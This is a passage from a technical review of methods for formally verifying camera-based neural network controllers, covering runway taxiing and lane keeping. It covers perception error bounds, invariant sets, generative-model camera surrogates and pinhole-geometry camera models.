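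The error bounds were chosen to cover a given share of the errors on a test set of simulator images. An aircraft starting on the centerline was safe with bounds covering 99.68% of those errors, but not with bounds covering 99.7%. By the linear estimate, safety should be lost when e_p + 0.59e_θ reaches about 10 m. The guarantee does not apply to images with errors beyond the bounds. If such images are as common in operation as in the test set, an aircraft that takes one picture a second will take one of them about every five minutes on average.

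Lin and colleagues also varied the steering gains. With a high cross-track gain, the aircraft overcorrected and left the runway. With a high heading gain, it drifted off while its estimates showed it aligned with the centerline. The linear equations explain both results. Taking errors of up to 1 m and 2 degrees again, and assuming that the steering responds continuously, we get:

| Cross-track gain | Heading gain | Shift per degree of heading error | Factor for time-varying errors | Largest deviation |
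|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.59 m | 1.01 | 2.2 m |
| 2.96 | 0.44 | 0.15 m | 1.57 | 2.0 m |
| 7.40 | 0.44 | 0.06 m | 2.38 | 2.7 m |
| 0.74 | 1.76 | 2.38 m | 1.00 | 5.8 m |

Raising the cross-track gain reduces the effect of heading errors, but it also makes the aircraft swing from side to side, and errors that change sign can then make the swing larger. Raising the heading gain stops the swing but lets a wrong heading estimate steer the aircraft further from the centerline.

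### Errors that last a few seconds

A large error causes limited deviation if it ends quickly. If the cross-track estimate is wrong by 3 m for 2 seconds, the aircraft is only 0.29 m off the centerline when the error ends. But it is pointing 2.8 degrees away, so it drifts for another 3 seconds. Its largest deviation is about 0.6 m, compared with 3 m if the error had continued. If the error lasts 5 seconds, the largest deviation is about 1.4 m.

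These figures assume that the size of the error is known. It may not be known for an image without a certificate, perhaps because the verifier ran out of time or the image differs too much from those already covered. The estimate for such an image may still be good, but a proof has to allow for any estimate, and therefore for any steering angle the aircraft can produce.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, give no steering limit for the runway aircraft, so we assume 12 degrees. That is about what the control law commands when the aircraft is 10 m off the centerline and pointing 10 degrees outward. At full steering, the heading changes by tan 12° = 0.213 radians per second, or 12.2 degrees per second. Starting parallel to the centerline, the aircraft drifts

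½ × 5 × 0.213 × τ² = 0.53τ² meters

in τ seconds. The formula slightly overstates the drift at large angles. It also leaves out what happens after the gap, when the aircraft is pointing away from the centerline and the controller has to turn it back. The table gives both distances for an aircraft that starts on the centerline and has perfect estimates after the gap, calculated with the original equations:

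| Length of gap | Deviation when the gap ends | Largest deviation afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.5 m | 2.1 m |
| 2 s | 2.1 m | 4.9 m |
| 3 s | 4.6 m | 9.4 m |

A gap of little more than 3 seconds without a certificate is enough to put the aircraft on course to leave the runway, although the deviation given by 0.53τ² alone would not reach the edge until 4.3 seconds. An aircraft that is already pointing outward has less time, since 5 degrees of heading adds 0.44 m of drift per second. Once the deviation peaks, the controller needs about 13 seconds to remove 90% of it, so another gap in that time would begin from a worse position.

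Cars have less room and move faster. Suppose that a car can drift 0.9 m before it leaves its lane and that wrong steering can accelerate it sideways at 3 m/s². It leaves the lane after √(2 × 0.9/3) = 0.77 seconds, or about 15 frames at 20 frames per second. To stop the drift before the lane edge, the car has to start steering back at the same acceleration within 0.55 seconds, or 10 full frames.

This calculation assumes a straight road, a car that starts in the middle of the lane and parallel to it, immediate full sideways acceleration and a driver who does not intervene. Real steering takes time to turn, so the available time is longer. The road patch attacks on OpenPilot took about 0.9 seconds on average, for somewhat smaller limits.

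### Errors that repeat from frame to frame

A runway marking stays in view while the aircraft approaches it. At 5 m/s, a marking visible from 30 m ahead to 5 m ahead appears in about five consecutive images at one image a second. If the network mistakes it for the centerline in one image, it will probably make a similar mistake in the others. Chakraborty and Bansal found that a runway marking caused the aircraft to leave the runway, and when they covered it, the aircraft taxied successfully. In their later work, Chakraborty and colleagues again identified well-lit runway markings as a cause of failure. A shadow that travels with the aircraft can stay in view even longer.

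Repeated errors can cause much more deviation than independent ones. If the cross-track error took a new, independent random value every second, with a standard deviation of 1 m, the deviation would have a standard deviation of only 0.27 m, because errors of opposite sign would partly cancel. A constant error of 1 m shifts the aircraft by 1 m. A safety calculation that assumes independence could therefore understate the deviation by a factor of almost four.

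Many controllers make this assumption. *Robust Offset-Free Lane-Keeping Control Framework for Vision-Only Automated Vehicles* (Lee, 2026) presents a controller that measures only a car's lateral offset and heading, both from a single camera. A Kalman filter, which combines a motion model with noisy measurements, estimates the other quantities the controller needs. The filter treats the camera's errors as random noise that has a mean of zero and is unrelated from one frame to the next.

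The controller is "offset-free" because it also estimates a steady disturbance, mainly the effect of road curvature, and steers to cancel it. In simulations on tight curves, this brings the steady lateral error close to zero. But the controller cannot remove a constant bias in the camera's lateral estimate, because its model includes a disturbance in the vehicle's motion but not in the measurement. It brings the measured offset to zero, which leaves the car off center by the amount of the bias.

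The induction argument avoids the problem by letting the error take any value within its bound at every step. Everett and colleagues do the same when they include measurement noise in their reachable sets. Like letting the environment change freely between steps, this is sound but pessimistic. It allows error sequences that no runway would produce, such as the largest possible error in both estimates, with matching signs, for half a minute.

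In the runway loop, almost all of the bound's pessimism comes from how long errors may last, since changes of sign add only 1%. If we could prove that no error lasts longer than 5 seconds and that the aircraft has time to recover before the next one, the bound for errors of 1 m and 2 degrees would fall from 2.2 m to about 1.05 m. The proof would need facts about the runway, such as how far apart the confusing markings are.

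### When the error bound depends on the vehicle's path

The analysis so far takes the error bound as given. With a trained network, the bound may hold only near the states where engineers collected training images, and the vehicle stays near those states only if the errors are small. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition under which the errors stay small and the vehicle stays near those states.

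They assume that the equations of motion are linear and known, that the controller is linear and that each state produces one image. They also need a limit on how fast the perception error grows with distance from the training data. Let R be the largest error on the training images, s the most the error can grow per unit of distance from the nearest training state, and r the distance within which that limit holds. If the vehicle is never further than D from the training states, its perception error E satisfies

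E ≤ R + sD

Let D₀ be the vehicle's distance from the training states if perception were perfect, and G the largest deviation that errors of size 1 can cause. Then

D ≤ D₀ + GE

Substituting the first inequality into the second gives

D ≤ (D₀ + GR)/(1 − sG)

The result holds if sG is less than 1 and the right-hand side is no larger than r. The proof is again by induction, and it is not circular because each state depends only on earlier errors. The bound at one step therefore establishes the bound at the next.

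The corresponding limit on the error is E ≤ (R + sD₀)/(1 − sG). Dean and colleagues omit the factor s in front of D₀ in their printed theorem, although their proof leads to it. The printed limit is loose when s is below 1, but it can be too small when s is above 1.

On the runway, G is 1.01 for cross-track errors. Suppose the training images come from the centerline, the cross-track estimation error on them is at most 0.3 m, and the heading estimate is perfect. If the error grows by 0.2 m for each meter away from the centerline, the aircraft stays within 0.38 m of the centerline. If it grows by 0.8 m per meter, the bound is 1.6 m. As the growth approaches 0.99 m per meter, the bound goes to infinity.

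The network that returns "0 m from the centerline" for every picture shows why such a limit is necessary. Its error always equals the aircraft's offset, so R is 0 and s is 1, and an aircraft that has drifted off the centerline does not return. Dean and colleagues prove more generally that, for a certain class of systems, if sG reaches 1, some error function with growth rate s prevents the vehicle from settling at its target. The condition therefore cannot be relaxed for those systems.

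To estimate s, they sample additional images around each training state and take the fastest observed growth in error. They then add a margin for the states between samples. The margin depends on how smooth the error function is, which they have to assume, and the number of samples grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

The assumption of one image per state excludes changes in lighting. Dean and colleagues note that the results extend to image variations with a bounded effect on the network's output. A frame certificate proves such a bound for one image. If the allowed changes shift the estimate by at most c at every state, we can add c to R. But the certificates would have to cover the images at all states near the training data, not only the training images.

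They tested the method on pictures of a moving white circle and on dashboard images from the driving simulator CARLA. In both cases, the controlled object moved like a point mass that can accelerate in any direction, which is much simpler than a car. For the driving images, they estimated position either with a neural network trained on about 30,000 images or with a program that matches visual features against 200 reference images. Across 200 runs of each setup, controllers designed with the condition stayed near the training data. Standard controllers that ignored the condition drove the vehicle away from the data until perception and control failed.

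### Invariant sets for lane keeping

*Control Invariant Sets for Neural Network Dynamical Systems and Recursive Feasibility* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025) separately defines two kinds of invariant set used in research on lane keeping. In a forward invariant set, the kind used so far, a car that starts inside the set stays inside under one fixed controller. In a control invariant set, every state has at least one allowed steering command that keeps the car inside, but a controller still has to choose that command.

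To compute a control invariant set, Li and colleagues divide the safe region into small boxes. They repeatedly delete every box from which they cannot show that one step leads back into the remaining boxes, until there are no more to delete. The procedure always ends because the number of boxes is finite, but it may end with an empty set. In their lane-keeping simulations, they use a neural network in place of the equations of motion.

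*Automaton-based Implicit Controlled Invariant Set Computation for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) gives example limits for a lane-keeping car traveling at 30 m/s. The car has to stay within 0.9 m of the lane center and keep its heading error below 0.05 radians (2.9 degrees). The road's curvature acts as a bounded disturbance that pushes the car off course. If the car can measure the curvature ahead, the method tolerates a larger range of curves.

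A delay between the command and the steering makes the problem harder. *Scalable Computation of Controlled Invariant Sets for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2020) studies a car whose steering responds ten steps late and whose controller receives the road's curvature eight steps ahead. The state grows from 4 numbers to 22, because it also includes the ten commands not yet carried out and the eight previewed curvature values. The computation took 249 seconds. With fewer than eight steps of preview, the invariant set was empty, so no controller could guarantee safety within the given limits. In a camera system, the time taken to process each image adds to such a delay.

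Invariant sets also help with testing. *Using control synthesis to generate corner cases* (2018) looks for failures in a given controller by starting test runs on the boundary of a lane-keeping set, where a vehicle has the least room to recover, and combining them with difficult road profiles.

*Adaptive MPC for Autonomous Lane Keeping* (2018) allows for uncertainty in the vehicle's motion by computing a set that is invariant for every possible value of an unknown offset. As the car gathers data and rules out some of those values, the set can grow but never shrink, although the proof applies to roads of constant curvature.

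*RNN Controller for Lane-Keeping Systems with Robustness and Safety Verification* (Quan, Kim and Chung, 2023) bounds the lateral error of a car steered by a recurrent neural network, which keeps a memory of earlier inputs. The bound is an ellipsoid around the desired state. At each step, its squared size is multiplied by a fixed factor ρ² and increased by an amount that depends on the disturbances. If ρ is below 1 and the added amount never exceeds b, the squared size levels off at no more than b/(1 − ρ²). As in the runway calculation, a limit on each disturbance gives a limit on the deviation at all times. However, the network receives the exact lateral offset and heading.

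The guarantee from a control invariant set also depends on the controller knowing the true state. Near the boundary, only a few steering commands may keep the car inside, and the right command for one position may be wrong for another 20 cm away. If the controller can't tell from the camera which position is correct, it needs a single command that works for both, and there may not be one. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, design controllers that account for measurement error, but Lin and colleagues point out that the function this method relies on may not exist if the error bound is too large.

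## Replacing the camera with a generative image model

The induction argument needs an error bound that holds for every image the camera could produce, but no formula defines this set of images for a verifier. Cai and colleagues give the example of a designer who wants to prove that a network recognizes every image of a car 5 m ahead as a car 5 m ahead. Those images vary with the car's appearance, the weather and everything else on the road, so nobody can specify the set in pixel values.

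A camera surrogate gets around this by changing the claim. Engineers train a generative network on example images until it produces a plausible picture for any given state, and the proof then covers every picture that this network can produce. A verifier can handle such a claim because the generator, unlike the outside world, is an explicit formula. In the equation for the loop, the surrogate ŝ takes the place of the camera s, and a few latent variables w take the place of the environment e:

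x(k+1) = f( x(k), g( h( ŝ( x(k), w ) ) ) )

### Building the runway surrogate

Katz et al. built the runway surrogate that Cai et al. and ArjomandBigdeli et al. reused. They started with 10,000 images from the X-Plane simulator, taken along a 200 m stretch that begins about 300 m down the runway. They spread the images evenly over cross-track errors up to 11 m and heading errors up to 30 degrees, so the data include the difficult views from near the runway's edge. They then reduced each image to 8 by 16 pixels with the usual preprocessing.

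They then trained a conditional generative adversarial network, which consists of a generator and a discriminator. The generator produces an image from the aircraft's state and two latent variables, each drawn at random between −1 and 1. The discriminator takes an image and a state and estimates the probability that the image is a real one for that state. It is trained to tell real images from generated ones, while the generator is trained to produce images that the discriminator rates as real. The discriminator should also reject realistic images that don't match the state, so the generator has to learn how the view changes with position and heading.

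Katz and colleagues intended the two latent variables to capture variation in the image that cross-track and heading error don't determine, such as whether the camera sees a painted dash or a gap. However, neither variable has a preassigned meaning, and training determines what each one changes.

The trained generator had convolutional layers, while most verifiers needed plain fully connected layers with ReLUs. Katz and colleagues therefore replaced it with a smaller network, a step known as distillation, and tried two ways of training the replacement. The adversarial version learned by trying to fool the large model's discriminator. The supervised version learned mainly to copy the large generator, by minimizing the average of

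‖ŝ_large(x, w) − ŝ_small(x, w)‖₁ − λD(ŝ_small(x, w), x)

The first term adds up the absolute differences between the two images' pixels. D is the discriminator's probability that the small network's image is real, and λ, set to 0.007, gives it a small weight. The small network has four hidden layers of 256 units and about 232,000 parameters.

The adversarial version seemed to produce only views of the gaps between dashes. This fault is called mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of image that the discriminator classifies as real. A proof based on this version would have left out every view containing a dash. Katz and colleagues used the supervised version instead.

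When they ran the first verification, they noticed that latent values near the ends of the range often produced images with artifacts. They cut the range of both variables to ±0.8, which removes 36% of the latent square and makes the proof easier because it no longer has to cover those images. The cut is harmless if the camera would never produce images like the ones removed. The remaining images matched the training data about as well as before, which supports the cut.

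Finally, they joined the two networks by using the generator's 128 output pixels as the perception network's 128 inputs. The combined network takes four inputs (p, θ and two latent variables) and returns the estimated state. Splitting the range of each input in half gives 16 pieces, compared with about 3 × 10³⁸ for the perception network alone.

Katz and colleagues divided the states into a grid of 128 by 128 cells, each 0.17 m by 0.47 degrees. For each cell, a verifier found the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent values in the box. These ranges were tight enough to prove that the aircraft stays on the runway from most starting states. The training set has only 10,000 images for 16,384 cells, so with random sampling we would expect more than half the cells to contain no training image. In those cells, the proof depends on how well the generator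 interpolates.

### How much of the real data the generator covers

A proof about generated images is useful only if the real images are among them, or close to them. Katz and colleagues measure this with a recall metric. For a real image oᵢ taken at state xᵢ, they compute the distance to the nearest image that the generator can produce:

dᵢ = min over w of ‖ŝ(xᵢ, w) − oᵢ‖₂

Recall at a distance r is the share of real images for which dᵢ is at most r. The metric uses a distance because an exact match is almost impossible. With four inputs, the generator's images form at most a four-dimensional surface in a 128-dimensional space, and changing a single pixel usually moves an image off that surface. Katz and colleagues solve the minimization with a verifier instead of trying random latent values, so dᵢ is the true nearest distance to within a small tolerance.

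The supervised generator had higher recall than the adversarial one, and its distances were smaller and less spread out. Its worst match was a picture from near the edge of the state range, with the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. The adversarial generator's worst match lacked large parts of the centerline dash. The metric therefore detects mode collapse, which is hard to see in individual pictures because each one may be realistic.

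Katz and colleagues computed the distances on the images they used for training. High recall on those images does not show that the generator covers new images, even from the same stretch of runway. They leave other weather and times of day to future work, so the metric also does not measure how far the generator is from a picture taken in rain or one showing the aircraft's own shadow.

A real image could also be a small distance from a generated one and still produce a noticeably different steering command. A distance of 1 corresponds to turning one pixel from white to black. In the stress tests by Julian and colleagues, pixel changes of at most 0.028, which amount to a distance of at most 0.028 × √128 = 0.32, were enough to take the aircraft off the runway. Those changes were chosen to do harm, unlike a generator's errors, but both can have the same distance under this metric.

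As a more direct check, Katz and colleagues compared the network's estimates on real and generated images. With both kinds of image, the estimates scattered similarly around the true values, and simulated runs from nine starting positions looked alike.

### Surrogates that produce one image per state

The latent variables make verification harder because the verifier has to allow for every latent value in the box at every step, and each variable widens the output range. *Deterministic World Models for Verification of Closed-loop Vision-based Systems* (Geng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) removes them by using a surrogate that takes only the state and returns a single image.

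The generative model is trained to match the real image pixel by pixel and to make the controller respond to the generated image as it does to the real one. Dark pixels get more weight in the pixel matching because the objects that matter in the tests are darker than the background. To match the controller's responses, the training loss adds the squared difference between the two control commands, multiplied by 0.001.

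The tests used 96-by-96-pixel images from standard control exercises such as balancing a pole on a cart. For each surrogate, Geng and colleagues measured how far the simulated run drifted from a run with the real images, and calculated a limit that should hold for 95% of runs:

| Surrogate | Pole on a cart | Car on a hill | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative adversarial network | 1.472 | 0.054 | 0.358 |
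| Deterministic, trained on pixels only | 0.111 | 0.029 | 0.054 |
| Deterministic, trained on pixels and commands | 0.093 | 0.022 | 0.049 |

Each distance is a sum of differences in position, angle and speed, so it has no single unit. Most of the improvement comes from removing the latent variables. Training on commands as well reduces the remaining drift by 9% to 24%. It also makes the surrogate specific to one controller, so retraining the controller would probably require retraining the surrogate.

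A surrogate with one image per state is the right model in these exercises, where the state fixes the image completely, but not on the runway. If the surrogate is trained only on p and θ, it has to produce the same image whether the camera sees a dash or a gap. The failures that Julian and colleagues found depended on the aircraft crossing the centerline in a gap, and a proof over one compromise image per state might miss them. We could add the aircraft's position along the dash pattern to the state. The proof would then also account for the dashes moving steadily instead of jumping between images, although the state would still omit lighting.

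One result from Geng and colleagues may show what happens when a surrogate is wrong. For the car on a hill, they write that the verifier, using the adversarial network's images, could not prove that any group of starting states reaches the goal, but this seems to conflict with their scores. In their tables, widening the reachable sets lowers the share of successful groups found, which makes sense only if a proved group counts as a positive result. On that reading, the verifier proved every group, although about a third contained runs that missed the goal with real images. If this reading is right, the proofs for those groups were correct for the generated images but false for the system with real images.

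### Latent variables with a physical meaning

Akinwande and colleagues keep the latent variables but tie them to measurable conditions. In their surrogate for a braking car, the only latent variable is the sun's angle above the horizon, from 0 to 90 degrees. They recorded this angle with every training image and trained the network to reproduce each image from the angle and the car's state. The state enters at the start of the network and determines the layout of the scene, while the sun's angle is used only near the end, to rescale and shift whole layers of the picture.

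When the latents are physical quantities, a range of latent values describes a range of conditions, so an engineer can claim that a proof covers every height of the sun. The adversarial network's latent range of ±0.8 doesn't correspond to physical conditions in this way. If verification finds a failure with physical latents, an engineer can also set the simulator's sun to the height in the counterexample and check whether the simulator's images cause the same failure.

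The chosen range determines how much image variation a proof covers. The earlier braking surrogate of Cai and colleagues has four latent variables, each limited to ±0.01. If its training drew them from ±1, as on the runway, the proof covers one part in 100 million of the latent space, so the images at a given distance barely vary. Cai and colleagues write that larger latent ranges will require more scalable methods. Such a restriction would be obvious in a physical range, because readers would recognize that a hundredth of a degree of sun height is very little variation.

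This design probably suits overall brightness better than a shadow that moves across the ground. The dashes on the runway pose a similar problem, because they change the layout of the picture without any change in p or θ. Akinwande and colleagues name no physical quantity for their runway surrogate's latent variables, and they ran their verification procedure only on the braking car. For the runway, they measured how closely each surrogate reproduces 1,002 held-out images:

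| Runway surrogate | Parameters | RMSE (lower is better) | SSIM (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large adversarial generator | 2,760,000 | 0.0414 | 0.855 |
| Distilled adversarial generator | 232,000 | 0.0407 | 0.849 |
| World model, small | 50,000 | 0.0368 | 0.867 |
| World model, medium | 136,000 | 0.0330 | 0.898 |
| World model, large | 231,000 | 0.0320 | 0.904 |

RMSE is the root mean square error per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. SSIM compares the structure of two images and equals 1 when they are identical. Akinwande and colleagues call their surrogate a "world model". The smallest world model scores better than the large adversarial generator with about one fifty-fifth of the parameters. The distilled generator also does worse, even though its training data included the test images. The large generator is a retrained copy because Katz and colleagues did not release the original.

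These scores compare one generated image with each real one. Akinwande and colleagues set the latent variables of all the runway surrogates to the middle of their range, so the dashes could not be adjusted to match each real image. Under this condition, a blurred average gets a lower RMSE than a sharp image with misplaced dashes. Suppose a pixel is white (1) in half of the real images and black (0) in the other half. A surrogate that always makes it gray (0.5) has an RMSE of 0.5. One that makes it black or white at random has an RMSE of 0.71, although only this second surrogate ever produces the right value. The second is better for a proof because the set of images it can generate includes the real ones. The recall metric would test this, but Akinwande and colleagues do not report it for their world models.

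More complex scenes are much harder to reproduce. On color images of the braking scene, the world model had an RMSE of 0.118, and a far larger adversarial network had an RMSE of 0.191. The adversarial networks reproduced the average brightness of the road scene but not its structure.

### An autoencoder with an open-loop guarantee

Parameshwaran and Wang (2025), in *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, use a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into eight numbers, and its decoder rebuilds the image from them. They trained it on 80-by-64-pixel dashboard images from the CARLA driving simulator. They joined the decoder to a network that steers directly from the image, so the verifier works with eight inputs instead of 5,120 pixels.

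The method defines what the steering network should do by sorting the training images by steering command and encoding each group. The smallest convex shape containing a group's codes becomes the input set. The verifier checks, for example, that every image decoded from the left-turn shape leads to a left turn. According to the paper's formula, the groups depend on the steering network's own outputs. The proof would then show that the network behaves consistently on images decoded from points between a group's codes, but not that turning left is correct for those images.

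The guarantee is open-loop and does not limit lateral deviation. The decoder does not take the vehicle's position as input, so the model cannot be used to predict which images would follow after the car has moved. Parameshwaran and Wang leave the analysis of the moving vehicle to future work. Closing the loop would require a set of codes for each position and heading, large enough for the decoder to produce every image the camera could take there.

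They also tested images with changed brightness or added blur. For each type and strength of change, they added altered copies to the data and trained a new autoencoder. One of their two steering networks, based on ResNet18, met all five requirements when brightness varied between 60% and 140% of the original, but failed two when it varied between 50% and 150%. Because the autoencoder learns the changes from examples, the proof covers its approximation of the altered images rather than the exact set.

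### Images the generator never produces

Every proof in this section holds only for generated images, a limit that both Cai and colleagues and Akinwande and colleagues state. It matters most for deliberate attacks, such as an adversarial sticker designed to have an effect that ordinary runway markings do not. A generator is trained to produce images like those in its data, so nothing in training on clean runways would lead it to produce such a sticker. Even if the generator had perfect recall on clean images, the proof would not cover the sticker.

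A network's response to ordinary markings is weak evidence of how it would respond to such attacks. Fremont and colleagues at first varied the position and appearance of a tire mark on the simulated runway, but dropped the mark because it had a negligible effect on Boeing's network. The dirty road patch looked almost as ordinary to a driver, but the attackers had optimized its pattern.

A proof carries over to the real camera if, at every state, the network's estimate on any real image lies within the range the verifier computed for the generated images. The generated images don't have to match the real ones pixel by pixel. Checking this condition on new real images with known positions would catch a generator whose images look right but lead to different steering. The check can't establish the condition for images nobody has collected, such as those with a sticker.

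### Adding pixel and patch changes to generated images

A surrogate could be combined with a frame certificate. Instead of checking only the generated image, the verifier would check a set of images around it. For small changes to every pixel, the input to the perception network becomes

o = ŝ(x, w) + n, with |nᵢ| ≤ δ for every pixel i

If every real image at a state lies within δ of some image the model generates for that state, a closed-loop proof that covers all images within δ of those generated at each state also covers the real camera.

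The bounding method needs little modification. On its way back from the output, CROWN reaches a linear function of the pixels before it enters the generator, and it can account for the pixel changes there as in an ordinary frame certificate. The invented two-pixel network from the discussion of frame certificates shows the effect. Suppose that a generator with one latent variable w between −1 and 1 produces the pixels

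x₁ = 0.5 + 0.05w

x₂ = 0.5 − 0.05w

On these images alone, the estimate ranges from −1 m to 1 m. If each pixel can also change by up to 0.05, CROWN's upper function is 20x₂ − 10, which equals −w + 20n₂ and is at most 2. Its lower function, 2.5x₁ + 17.5x₂ − 10.5, is at least −2.25. The certified range is therefore −2.25 m to 2 m, while the true range is −2 m to 2 m.

The verifier could treat a sticker of 2 by 2 squares as it would in a frame certificate and use generated values for the rest of the picture. With 105 sticker positions and 16,384 cells of states, it would have to find the smallest and largest steering angles in about 1.7 million cases. If some sticker can produce almost any steering angle, a proof that allows a sticker in every image will fail. The proof would then need a limit on how long the sticker stays in view, as in the earlier calculation for gaps without a certificate.

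The stress tests suggest that allowing small pixel changes isn't enough to cover the difference between the surrogate's images and the camera's. The best runway surrogate has an RMSE of 0.0320, so some pixels in the held-out images must differ from the generated ones by at least that much. A δ large enough to cover those differences would exceed 0.028, where the first failure appeared, so the proof would probably fail. Adjusting the latent variables to each image would reduce the mismatch by an unknown amount. It would be more promising to allow large changes only where the surrogate is inaccurate, for example along the edges of painted lines.

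In 2021, Katz and colleagues listed combining generated images with pixel noise as future work. As of early December 2026, a few arXiv searches had found no closed-loop proof that adds a set of pixel or patch perturbations to each generated image. *SAVER* runs the closed loop with pixel noise, but it uses simulator images and gives no worst-case bound.

*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts* (2022) applies a related method to image classification, with no vehicle or sequence of images. It starts from one real image and uses a generative model to define a set of altered versions, which can include shifts in conditions that no simple pixel limit would describe. A verifier then checks that a classifier correctly labels every image in the set. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis that presents the same framework, points out that such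 a proof is only as good as the generative model's match to real changes. It proposes that people inspect both the changes the model has learned and the counterexamples the verifier finds.

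## Describing the camera by exact geometry

Paint on a flat runway has a known shape and position, so a designer can calculate where it will appear in the image instead of training a network to generate the image. The camera s in the loop equation then becomes an explicit formula. The formula cannot add nonexistent lines or misplace real ones, as a learned image model can, but it includes only the objects someone has described.

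### Where the centerline appears

The usual formula is that of a pinhole camera, in which light passes in straight lines through a single point onto a flat sensor. Suppose that the camera is H meters above the ground, looks horizontally in the direction the aircraft is pointing, and has a focal length of F pixels. A point on the ground d meters ahead and X meters to the right appears at

u = FX/d pixels to the right of the middle of the image

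v = FH/d pixels below the horizon

Count p and θ as positive to the left. The centerline is then p/cos θ + d tan θ meters to the right at distance d. Putting this in for X and eliminating d gives

u = v · p/(H cos θ) + F tan θ

The centerline is therefore straight in the image too. Cross-track error tilts it, and heading error moves the point where it meets the horizon.

With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera 2 m up, the ground 10 m ahead appears 200 pixels below the horizon, and the ground 20 m ahead appears 100 pixels below it. The table gives the line's position in pixels to the right of the middle:

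| Cross-track error | Heading error | Line at 10 m | Line at 20 m | Line at the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0° | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 m | 0° | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| 0 m | 2° | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| 1 m | 2° | 135 | 85 | 35 |

One row is not enough to tell an offset from a heading error. At 10 m, an offset of 1 m puts the line in the same place as a heading error of 5.7 degrees.

The formula is short but hard for a verifier to handle. It is nonlinear because it divides by distance, and in a black-and-white image a pixel switches abruptly from one color to the other when the line enters it.

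### A camera written as a neural network

In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) convert the camera's projection into a ReLU network and attach it to the network that controls a landing aircraft. They calculate the camera network's weights from the geometry instead of training it. A standard verifier can then analyze the camera and controller together.

A ReLU network can compute only piecewise linear functions, so it cannot compute the division. Santa Cruz and Shoukry therefore change the network's inputs from the aircraft's position and pitch to the image coordinates of the two ends of a runway edge, (ζ₁, ζ₂) and (ζ₃, ζ₄), and the combination ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃. This moves the division out of the network and into the equations of motion.

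The network then turns a pixel white if the runway edge crosses any of the pixel's four sides. Two line segments cross when the endpoints of each lie on opposite sides of the line through the other. The sign of a linear function of these five inputs shows which side an endpoint is on. Comparing the signs takes only absolute values, which ReLUs can compute because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The test needs 68 ReLUs per pixel, or 17,408 for one runway edge in a 16-by-16 image.

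The same idea would work for taxiing. Suppose the inputs are the centerline's slope, a = p/(H cos θ), and the point where it crosses the horizon, b = F tan θ. Then the sign of av + b − u determines which side of the line a pixel corner at (u, v) is on, and this expression is linear in a and b.

To close the loop, Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the image coordinates into 4,096 cells. They calculate where the aircraft goes from each cell if its command differs from the command at the cell's center by at most a tolerance μ. They find a large μ that still keeps the aircraft safe, then use a verifier to check that the controller stays within that tolerance.

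Their test aircraft flies at 25 m/s and always heads toward the runway, while the controller sets only how fast the pitch changes. They report that it avoids one unsafe region, around a point 200 m up. The verifier took 76 seconds per cell on average, or 3.6 days for all 4,096 cells at that rate. The guarantee covers only 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the tolerance of 1.1 radians (63 degrees) per second suggests the property was easy to satisfy. Since nothing steers the aircraft sideways, the result does not bound lateral deviation.

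### Grouping positions that produce the same image

The sudden flips of pixels can also help, because the image stays the same between flips. In *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, Habeeb, Deka and colleagues (2023) describe a scene as a set of colored triangles. In their camera model, the image depends only on which pixels the triangles' corners fall in, so it does not change if the camera moves so little that every corner stays in its pixel. They call a set of camera positions that all produce the same image an image-invariant region. For the camera in the example above, a corner 10 m ahead leaves its pixel column after at most 1 cm of sideways movement.

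The controller gives the same command throughout such a region, so the network only has to be run once there, and no verifier has to analyze it. The regions are also easy to calculate. A corner stays in its column if F times its sideways distance, divided by its distance ahead, stays between two whole numbers. Multiplying by the distance ahead turns this condition into linear inequalities in the camera's position.

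The procedure splits the starting positions into regions, moves each one according to its command, checks the space it sweeps through for obstacles, and splits the result again. This gives an exact answer, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps. A second version groups regions that have the same command and moves the smallest convex shape that contains each group. That shape may include unreachable positions, so when it hits an obstacle, the program traces the collision back to check whether a real run could cause it.

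Habeeb and colleagues tested both versions on a model of a road-following drone that takes 49-by-49-pixel color images and chooses between left, straight and right. The drone had to travel about 10 m past tree-like obstacles, in most cases starting anywhere in a cube 1 cm wide. With a 30-minute limit, the exact version proved two of the 18 test cases safe, found collisions in seven and ran out of time on nine. The grouped version had no time limit and settled all 18, the slowest in about 45 minutes.

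They also compared a search based on these regions with random simulation. In seven scenes where collisions were rare, half an hour of simulation found none, while the region search found between 1 and 12 in each. Where collisions were common, simulation found more.

Finding every region becomes impractical in a detailed scene. Habeeb, D’Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, instead compute one interval image for a block of positions. This image stores a range of red, green and blue values for each pixel that covers every image the camera could take from that block. The verifier α,β-CROWN then determines which commands are possible. If the resulting set of paths hits an obstacle, the program splits the block into smaller ones to check whether the collision is real.

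The older program hung on every scene with more than 700 edges, while the interval method handled a model of London streets with 95,850 edges in about 76 hours. But on one small scene the interval method took over three hours, compared with about two minutes for the older program, because its color ranges were too loose and it had to split the starting block into 240 pieces.

The later tests include a warehouse robot that follows a yellow line on the floor, a task close to lane keeping. In the largest warehouse, proving a 10.5 m run safe took about 36 hours. Runs of 25.5 m were still undecided after 20 hours.

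The camera never turns in either study. A "left" command moves the vehicle diagonally while it keeps facing forward, so heading error is always zero. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues outline an extension in which all positions in a region share one heading, but a taxiing proof has to start from a range of headings. It also has to cover far more than a 1 cm cube, since covering starting positions up to 5 m either side of the centerline would take 1,000 such cubes side by side.

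### Bounding each pixel as objects move

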